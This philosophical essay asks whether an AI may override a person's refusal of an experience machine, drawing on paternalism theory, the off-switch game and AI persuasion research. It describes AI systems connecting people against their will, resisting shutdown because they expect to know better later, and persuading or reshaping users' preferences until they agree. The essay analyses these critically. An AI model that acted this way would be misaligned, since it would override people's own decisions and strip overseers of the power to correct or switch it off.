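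Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks the mistake is to consider only one of the options. She discusses a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted this approval. But if he had left the boy's legs alone, his son would have been glad of that too, and with better reason. The broken legs took away most of the other lives he could have led, and people tend to adjust their preferences to what they can still have. The machine narrows Mara's options even more. If the AI leaves her out, she will be glad of that for reasons she already holds. Howard's comparison of a person's likely attitudes under both options therefore favours leaving Mara alone.

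A person's approval of an intervention may count even if the intervention caused it. Howard takes an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to make a patient give up a philosophical belief. Rawls thought it irrelevant that she might later endorse the treatment. Howard replies that all our values have causes. A child may come to love music only because her parents made her take piano lessons, but she can then give good reasons for loving it.

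Mara's approval is weak evidence that the machine is good for her, because she would probably approve either way. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be better or worse for her than ordinary life. Suppose also that 95 of every 100 people who were better off inside would approve afterwards, and so would 90 of every 100 who were worse off. With 100 people in each group, 185 would approve, and only 95 of them, or 51 percent, would be better off. The AI therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that she is glad. It would learn more if she asked to leave, because only 5 of the people who were better off would do that, compared with 10 of those who were worse off.

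On the authority view, even perfect evidence of later approval would not be enough. If a friend borrows your car without asking, you can forgive him when he returns it, but he did not have your permission when he took it. Mara might not even forgive. Howard describes a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. The child can be pleased with the money and still think his father should never have gambled the fund.

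### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that you can't make some choices rationally by imagining how each life would feel and picking the better one. She imagines that your friends have become vampires, and they all tell you that it is marvellous and that you can't understand it until you become one. You can't imagine the life well enough to judge it, and becoming a vampire would change your tastes. You might instead choose by asking whether you want to find out who you would become.

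Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, answers a similar argument about motherhood by saying that even if a woman can't imagine being a mother, she can rely on what others say about its value. One objection is that parents are glad their children exist and wrongly treat this as a sign that they chose well. Testimony about the machine would have the same weakness, and there would be very little of it, since users of the 1989 version never come out.

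Paul's argument casts doubt on Mara's refusal if she based it on a forecast of how the machine would feel. But she may have refused because she doesn't want to become someone who is content with imaginary friends. You could refuse a drug that would make you enjoy cruelty without wondering how much you would enjoy it. And if nobody can rationally compare the two lives from outside, that is hardly a reason to let the AI choose for her.

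### Asking to stay and asking to leave

Suppose that Mara learns the truth after ten years in the machine and asks to stay. The AI wronged her by connecting her, but if it now pulled her out because she had once refused, it would be overruling a competent adult again. On the authority view, she may stay. It is galling that the AI gets the result it wanted, and someone else should ask her what she wants, preferably after offering her a few weeks outside. If the machine keeps her too euphoric to weigh anything, her request is not a competent decision, and her last competent decision, to stay out, still stands.

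Some people try to bind their future selves. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to be freed. Gerald Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since he wanted protection from that kind of change.

Suppose Nora tells the AI on entering that it must never let her out, even if she begs. Five years later a fault reveals that she is in the machine, and she calmly asks to leave. The AI should let her go. Unlike Odysseus, who was under a spell that would soon pass and leave him free to run his own life again, Nora is thinking clearly, knows what the machine is like, and will never be free again if the AI refuses. In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes, Mill declined to trust a judgement made before experience and "not suffered to be reversed even after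 experience has condemned it". The AI could fairly make her wait a day if she had asked for that as a protection against panic.

Earlier wishes carry more weight when the later self can't make a competent decision. Suppose Mara refuses the machine in writing, then develops dementia and would now be delighted with it. Groll outlines how philosophers disagree about such patients. Ronald Dworkin put what the competent person thought made her life worthwhile ahead of how things feel to her later, which would keep Mara out of the machine. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set aside an advance directive when a patient's present life offers her reasonable pleasure. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and so keep some authority over their own well-being. More data about bliss would not settle the dispute, because these philosophers disagree about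 whose view of Mara's good should count.

### The minority who say yes

Some people, like Nora, would accept the machine for life. If others must respect a competent refusal, it seems they should at least not interfere with a competent acceptance. Nobody has to build Nora a machine, but suppose a company already has one and is willing to let her use it. A government that barred her from it purely for her own good would be treating her decision just as the AI treats Mara's refusal when it connects her anyway.

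Entering for life does differ from refusing, because it ends her power to decide anything else about her real life. Mill was otherwise strictly opposed to paternalism, but he thought nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up. Gerald Dworkin develops this idea, arguing that because we know we are sometimes foolish, we would rationally agree in advance to some protection, as a kind of insurance, against choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He thinks paternalism is easiest to accept when it preserves a person's ability to make and carry out her own decisions.

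*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) defends Mill's stricter position. Arneson distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for them. Stopping Nora would leave her with more freedom later but take away her autonomy now. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and anyone who rejects it will have trouble explaining why people may take monastic vows or have children. But slavery also requires a master who will stop the slave from leaving. If the company promises to keep Nora inside even when she knowingly asks to come out, its contract resembles slavery in this respect, and nobody should enforce that part of it.

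We could also protect Nora without forbidding anything. For suicide, Gerald Dworkin suggests a waiting period and a board that would talk to the person but could not veto the decision. He also says a society should use the least restrictive means available, even if it costs more. For Nora, that might mean a month's delay, a check that nobody has manipulated her into agreeing, and a machine that, like Nozick's first one, has regular exits.

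Being able to leave the machine is valuable even to someone who cares only about welfare. Suppose Nora's ordinary life is worth 60 units to her, and life in the machine would be worth either 100 or 20, with equal chances. Entering for life is then worth 60 on average, the same as staying out. If she can leave after two years, she gets 100 if the machine suits her and roughly 60 if it doesn't, an average of about 80. This assumes she can tell whether her life in the machine is worth 100 or 20, but she would learn from a trial only how the machine feels.

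Nora may still insist on the version without exits, because coming out every two years would depress her. If she repeats this after the delay, the authority view allows others to decline to help her but not to stop her for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's insurance argument might allow them to stop her. The table follows the authority view and marks where its defenders still need evidence.

| Case | What a right settles | What evidence has to settle |
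|---|---|---|
| A competent adult refuses | Leave her out | Nothing further |
| An infant | Keep an exit, so that she can decide later | Which childhood is better for her |
| An adult who can't decide even with help | Nobody may ignore her good | What is good for her, counting her wishes |
| An adult nobody has asked | Ask her first | Nothing, unless asking is impossible |
| An unconscious patient who will otherwise die | Follow any earlier decision that applies | What she would choose or what is good for her |
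| Someone created inside | Her own decisions, once she can make them | Whether to create such a life |
| Someone inside unknowingly, after refusing | Tell her and offer release | Nothing further |
| Someone inside unknowingly since birth | Her decision, once she knows | Whether she would want to know |
| Someone who refuses but would later be glad | Leave her out | Nothing further |
| Someone inside who knowingly asks to stay | Don't remove her for her own good | Whether she is competent |
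| Someone who promised to stay and asks to leave | Let her out | Whether this is a passing panic |
| Someone with dementia who refused earlier | Disputed | Whether she can still value things |
| A competent adult who accepts for life | Don't stop her for her own good | Whether her acceptance is voluntary |

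## What an AI would do under each view

On the evidence view, an AI uses Mara's refusal to update its estimate of what is good for her. On the ingredient view, it also subtracts from the value of connecting her to the machine because she refused. On the authority view, it rules out connecting her. Researchers have worked out the evidence-based procedure in the most detail, though for off switches rather than experience machines.

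### Asking permission in order to learn

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to remove that reason by giving a robot the goal of doing what is best for one human, while leaving it unsure exactly what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide. If she allows the plan exactly when it is good for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does better if it is unsure whether the plan is good for her, because her decision reveals the answer.

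*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes in the 60 percent of cases where she would benefit, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

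Mara's case has the same structure. Connecting her without asking corresponds to bypassing the human, and her refusal corresponds to pressing the switch. Suppose the AI thinks the machine has a 60 percent chance of making her 10 units better off and a 40 percent chance of making her 10 units worse off. Connecting her without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2 units. If she always answers correctly, she accepts whenever she would gain and refuses whenever she would lose, so asking and obeying has an expected value of 6 units. An AI that cares only about her welfare then has a good reason to ask.

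But if Mara errs at the same rate *e* whichever life is better for her, she accepts a better life with probability 0.6(1 − *e*) and a worse one with probability 0.4*e*. Asking her and obeying is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| How often Mara errs | Asking and obeying | Connecting her unasked | Chance the machine is better for her if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 2 | 0% |
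| 20% | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 60% |

If Mara's error rate is above 40 percent, the AI does better by not asking. As the last column shows, the machine is then still more likely to be better for her than worse even after she has refused it, so obeying her refusal lowers her expected welfare.

Neth points out that deferring to someone is different from learning from them. An AI that could hear Mara's answer and then decide for itself would lose nothing by listening, provided that it reasons well and listening takes no time or resources. But if she is wrong half the time, it would connect her to the machine whatever she said.

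The 40 percent threshold is also the AI's own chance of being wrong about the machine. Suppose the AI thinks the machine is better for Mara with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, and that she is mistaken with probability *e*. Connecting her without asking is worth 20*p* − 10, and asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the AI asks only if it thinks Mara is less likely to be mistaken than it is. An AI that was 99 percent sure the machine was better for her would not ask if her error rate were above 1 percent.

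In a second version of Rob's case, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel, whose value to her lies anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers accurately. If Alice gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob should book without asking.

If the AI is certain that the machine would give Mara 10 units, connecting her is worth 10 and asking is worth 10(1 − *e*), so it can't gain by asking and loses if she might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is sure what its human wants has reason to defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Most of us would agree, but the calculation would treat a competent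 adult with a high enough error rate the same way, because nothing in it distinguishes the adult from the toddler.

### What debunking does to the calculation

Under this procedure, evidence of bias can lead the AI to stop asking. With the 20 percent error rate of an unbiased person in the earlier example, asking is worth 4 units, so the AI asks. If a psychologist then shows that people refuse 70 percent of the good machines, the AI expects Mara to accept only 30 percent of them and still accept 20 percent of the bad ones. Asking is now worth 1.8 − 0.8, or 1 unit, which is less than the 2 units from connecting her unasked, so the AI connects her without asking.

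Asking can still be worthwhile if people's only bias is toward refusing. If Mara never accepted a machine that was bad for her, asking would be worth 6(1 − *e*), where *e* is now the share of good machines she refuses. This stays above 2 until she refuses two thirds of them. To show that the AI shouldn't ask, one would need to know how often people wrongly accept as well as how often they wrongly refuse, and no survey about the machine has measured either.

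Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly considered a human who makes mistakes when little is at stake. Under that model, Mara would hardly ever be wrong about something as important as the rest of her life. But an attachment to the familiar need not weaken as the stakes rise, and may well get stronger, so a critic would probably need a model in which she is more likely to be wrong.

Designers could try to protect Mara by making the AI less sure of itself. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But the lower rows of the table show that uncertainty isn't enough, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence supports creates less value for the people it serves. An AI too unsure to connect Mara to the machine might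 also be too unsure to recommend that she see a dentist.

### A rule without an error rate

On the authority view, the AI may connect Mara only if she agrees. This rule doesn't depend on her error rate, so research about bias can't change what it requires. If the AI is certain that the machine would give her 10 units and she refuses, it still obeys her. She forgoes all 10 units, and someone who holds the authority view accepts that loss.

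The ingredient view falls in between. Suppose that overriding Mara's refusal lowers her well-being by 3 units, apart from the machine's effect on her. After she refuses, the AI should connect her only if it estimates her gain from the machine at more than 3 units, which requires at least a 65 percent chance that the machine is better for her. In the bottom row of the table the chance is 60 percent, so an AI on the evidence view connects her and an AI on the ingredient view does not. If both became certain that she would gain the 10 units, both would connect her.

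To make an AI follow the authority view, it is better to treat the need for Mara's permission as a limit on what the AI itself may do, and let it pursue her welfare within that limit, than to raise the ingredient view's penalty for overriding a refusal. If an engineer raises the penalty from 3 to 50, or even to a million, the benefits of a good enough machine can still outweigh it. An infinite penalty would make the AI avoid even the smallest risk of acting against someone's will, and it might do nothing, since almost any action carries some such risk. Either penalty also gives the AI a reason to reduce the number of refusals it hears, for example by never asking.

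Under this rule, the AI still has to decide whether Mara is competent and whether she understood the offer. Like a doctor who dislikes a patient's refusal, it has an incentive to find her incompetent. So the AI that hopes to benefit her shouldn't be the only judge of whether her refusal counts.

### Deference that runs out

Even if Mara is a good judge, an AI that asks only to learn may eventually have nothing left to learn from her. This is the main point of *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group at Berkeley.

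In the article's example, an AI believes that one of three goals is right and that humans know which. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that it has picked the wrong goal. If the two remaining goals call for very different actions, the AI may do better to shut down and let the humans pursue the right one than to aim at a compromise. This is the behaviour that Russell's group wanted. But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. It will prefer this if it is better than the humans at getting things done.

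The AI has the same option in Mara's case. Suppose it could find out how she would fare by studying her medical records, her diaries and a detailed model of her brain. If that method never failed, it would be worth 6 units, the same as asking a Mara who never errs. If she errs 10 percent of the time, asking is worth only 5, so the AI should study her and not be bound by her answer. Her refusal becomes one piece of evidence among many, and the AI no longer has a reason to obey it once the evidence is complete. Arbital adds that an AI that expects to know better later has a reason to resist correction now. So Mara's AI might keep her from switching it off this year because it expects to be able to benefit her next year.

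The AI might know exactly how Mara would feel in the machine and still be unsure whether hedonism is true, and more study might not settle it. In Arbital's account, an AI that can't resolve its remaining doubt acts on a weighted average of the possibilities. If it gives hedonism a 60 percent chance, and the machine is worth 10 units to Mara if hedonism is true and −10 if it is false, the average is 2 and the AI connects her. Its doubt would keep her out of the machine only if the average were below zero.

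Defenders of Russell's approach can reasonably reply that if the AI's starting assumptions include the truth about what is good for people, then by the time it stops deferring to Mara it will know whether the machine is good for her, and it will connect her only if it is. The danger is that the designers get those assumptions wrong. If they never allowed for the possibility that contact with reality is good in itself, the AI could study Mara for decades and conclude only that her habit of refusing pleasure makes her worse off. Neth makes a related complaint about misleading answers. AI was meant to defer because nobody knows how to write down the right goal, but if it defers only when its starting beliefs are reasonable, somebody has to write those beliefs down correctly instead.

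People who hold the evidence view can accept this reply. On the authority view, the reply does not address the problem, which is that even an AI with perfect assumptions would treat Mara as a source of information it can stop consulting.

### What an idealised Mara would want

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but the same idea applies to one person.

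In Mara's case, this is an informed-preference view with very demanding conditions. Fumagalli asked only for accurate information and careful judgement, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has to predict what she would want after improvements that no human has undergone. Her actual refusal is evidence the AI can use in making that prediction. If it concludes that an idealised Mara would choose the machine, it has no further reason to leave the real Mara out of it, unless it also gives weight to her actual wishes.

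Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, list the proposal among methods that treat one set of preferences as correct. They object that choosing that set requires a value judgement. As with preference purification, there may be no definite answer, and the designers' choice of how to improve Mara could decide the result. She may come to want the machine if they improve her mainly by acquainting her with intense pleasure, or to want reality even more if they have her live through a hundred betrayals and discover each one.

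The best defence of the proposal is that an idealised Mara might want the AI to obey the real Mara. People often want to make their own decisions even when they know that someone else would choose better, and knowing more may not change that. The AI would then leave her out of the machine. But her safety would depend on the AI's prediction of what her idealised self would say about her rights. If the AI predicted that her idealised self would overrule her, her own refusal wouldn't protect her.

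### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Writers on AI risk have long used forced bliss as an example of how good intentions could go wrong. In the example, programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people happy. The AI concludes that the surest way is a dopamine drip, and puts everyone on one while they scream in protest.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that this story is close to incoherent, because the nanny AI claims to be doing what people asked for while forcing on them something they are begging it not to do. Most of us would think a human who proposed this was insane, so Loosemore thought we should at least presume that such an AI would not be intelligent either. He blamed the story's hidden assumption that the AI treats its own conclusions as always correct. An intelligent system would know that it makes mistakes, and would take universal horror as a sign that it had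 made one. His objection did not extend to people who choose to wirehead themselves, though he thought that letting them do so raised serious and unanswered questions.

Critics answered that a computer can be extremely good at solving a problem as stated without detecting that the problem was stated wrongly. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer program to design a weight-loss diet for himself, and it recommended hundreds of gallons of vinegar. Dantzig could see the error and correct the program, but a more powerful system might carry out its plan before anyone had time to check it.

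The permission calculation suggests that Loosemore was right about an AI that never lets protests change its estimate, because ignoring evidence is a failure of intelligence. But he seems to have been wrong about an AI that admits it might be mistaken and still overrides people. An AI that is 90 percent sure of its plan, and thinks people misjudge such plans 30 percent of the time, has considered its own fallibility and decided that people are more fallible. Even a billion protests might not change its mind if it attributed them all to the same bias, since they would then give it little more evidence than one. This AI may have a bad theory of well-being or exaggerate human error, but it is not illogical, and intelligent people make both mistakes.

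Loosemore's argument is about what a competent AI would do, so it supports the evidence view at most. It is not an objection to a drip that really would leave everyone better off.

### Working for a yes

A rule that requires Mara's permission doesn't stop an AI from trying to get it. Suppose the AI is 80 percent sure that the machine is good for her, so it values connecting her at 8 − 2, or 6 units. If each conversation has a 10 percent chance of changing her mind, the AI values it at 0.6 units and has a reason to start another the next day. After ten conversations, the chance that she has given in at least once is about 65 percent, and giving in once puts her in the machine for life.

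Carroll and colleagues study this problem for AI systems in general. People's preferences change, and an AI can help change them, but most methods of training an AI assume that they stay fixed. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates it at −100, but after he becomes a conspiracy theorist he rates it at 100. An AI that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. Bob really is satisfied afterwards, so the AI does not need to deceive anyone about its success.

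They compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either encourages the AI to influence the person in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be of much use. Six of the eight apply to Mara in ways similar to the earlier arguments about pills, promises and later gladness.

| Preferences the AI serves | What it does about Mara | What goes wrong |
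|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Connects her or changes her mind | Years of later contentment outweigh her refusal |
| Those she has at the end | Connects her or changes her mind | Her refusal counts for nothing |
| Those she has at the start | Leaves her out | It would also keep Nora inside after she asks to leave |
| Those she would develop without the AI | Leaves her out, unless she would have come round by herself | It can't help her improve on what she would have wanted anyway |
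| One set that the designers treat as correct | Depends on the designers | Their theory of the good decides |
| All those she could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves her out | It would turn Nora away if any version of her could object |

The last of these, which compares each plan with what would happen if the AI did nothing, is closest to a rule of permission. Carroll and colleagues suggest it as a way to allow only clearly desirable influence. It protects Mara well, but gives the same protection to Nora, who doesn't want it. An authority theorist would prefer to let the actual Nora decide and consider separately whether somebody had manipulated her.

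### How persuasive an AI can be

Experiments now support that worry. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by about 8 points out of 100, and the AI shifted it by 4 to 5 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

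In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity after talking either to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

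These results don't show that an AI could talk Mara into the machine. Changing your mind about a policy or giving away part of a pound is much easier than leaving everyone you know, and the participants had all volunteered for such conversations. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, they found no effect on a new decision about donating.

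That is reassuring about political opinions, because people can go back to their old ones, but much less so about a machine people enter for life. If Mara agrees on Monday and enters on Tuesday, her agreement needs to last only a day. The month's delay that seemed sensible for Nora might be too short for someone an AI had persuaded. A year's delay, during which the AI may not raise the subject, would better test whether the person had made up their own mind.

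Bob's doctor may also try to change his mind, but she has other patients and a limited number of arguments. The AI can continue indefinitely and choose the claims most likely to persuade the woman refusing the machine. Someone who holds the authority view should therefore say more about how the AI may seek her permission. It could give its reasons once, at a pace she can follow, and stop when she asks. Someone who gains nothing from her agreement should take her final answer.

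Designers could also remove the AI's motive to wear Mara down by making it indifferent to her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe similar earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. But an AI that was indifferent to Mara's answer would also have no reason to correct her if she refused because of a misunderstanding, so its designers would have to give it a separate duty to inform her.

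### Assistants that aim at flourishing

Most present-day assistants learn from people's ratings of their replies, and two papers argue that these ratings aren't enough. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that what a person wants to hear often differs from what will serve her in the long run, and that assistants trained on immediate approval tend to flatter. It calls for companies to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Both papers start from something like the debunker's premise, that what people ask for is an unreliable guide to what is good for them. Both therefore need to explain why the assistants they propose wouldn't treat Mara as the nanny would.

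Laukkonen and colleagues accept that their programme could become paternalistic, especially if a system has hidden values and nudges everyone towards them. In response, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help bring her actions into line with her own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those aims. They think individuals and communities should be able to choose what their systems pursue, and that someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

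Anderson and colleagues give a more practical answer, a well-being mode that users have to opt in to. Users can choose whether the assistant carries out requests as a concierge, thinks along with them as a collaborator or challenges them as a coach. The assistant states its objectives and gives reasons when it disagrees, and the user can overrule it.

These answers sensibly combine two of the views. The assistant treats what the user says as fallible evidence when it decides what to advise, and as final when it decides what to do. A critic could still object to some of the comparisons made by Anderson and colleagues, who liken a good assistant to therapists and mentors but also to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. Guidance is compatible with the authority view when the person guided can dismiss the guide, as an adult can dismiss her therapist but a child can't dismiss her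 parents.

What an AI would do also depends on which outcomes its training measures. Anderson and colleagues suggest training assistants on delayed outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards a person's goals. If an AI connected Mara to the machine in her sleep, she would never regret it, and she would report excellent progress on a novel that didn't exist. They also mention more accurate beliefs as an outcome, and the machine would score very badly on that. But if an engineer kept only the outcomes that are easiest to collect, which are mostly people's own reports, the resulting system would rate the machine very highly.

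Developers make similar choices when they write the documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Nearly any such document can mention both autonomy and well-being, so the specific instructions matter more than whether it mentions them. An instruction to *weigh* a user's autonomy against her welfare lets a large enough benefit override her refusal. An instruction to *accept* her decision about her own life, after raising any concerns, expresses the authority view. An instruction to serve what she would want on reflection expresses an informed-preference view, and leaves the AI to work out what that is. All three lead to the same behaviour when she asks for help with a diet, but not when the AI is sure it could make her far happier against her will.

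The power to overrule an assistant also matters only while the user can use it. Once Nora has entered the 1989 machine, she no longer knows there is anything to overrule. An assistant that strictly followed the rules of Anderson and colleagues could discuss the machine with her, argue for or against it, and help her try a version with regular exits. It could not itself keep her in a machine she had forgotten entering, even though she had asked it to.
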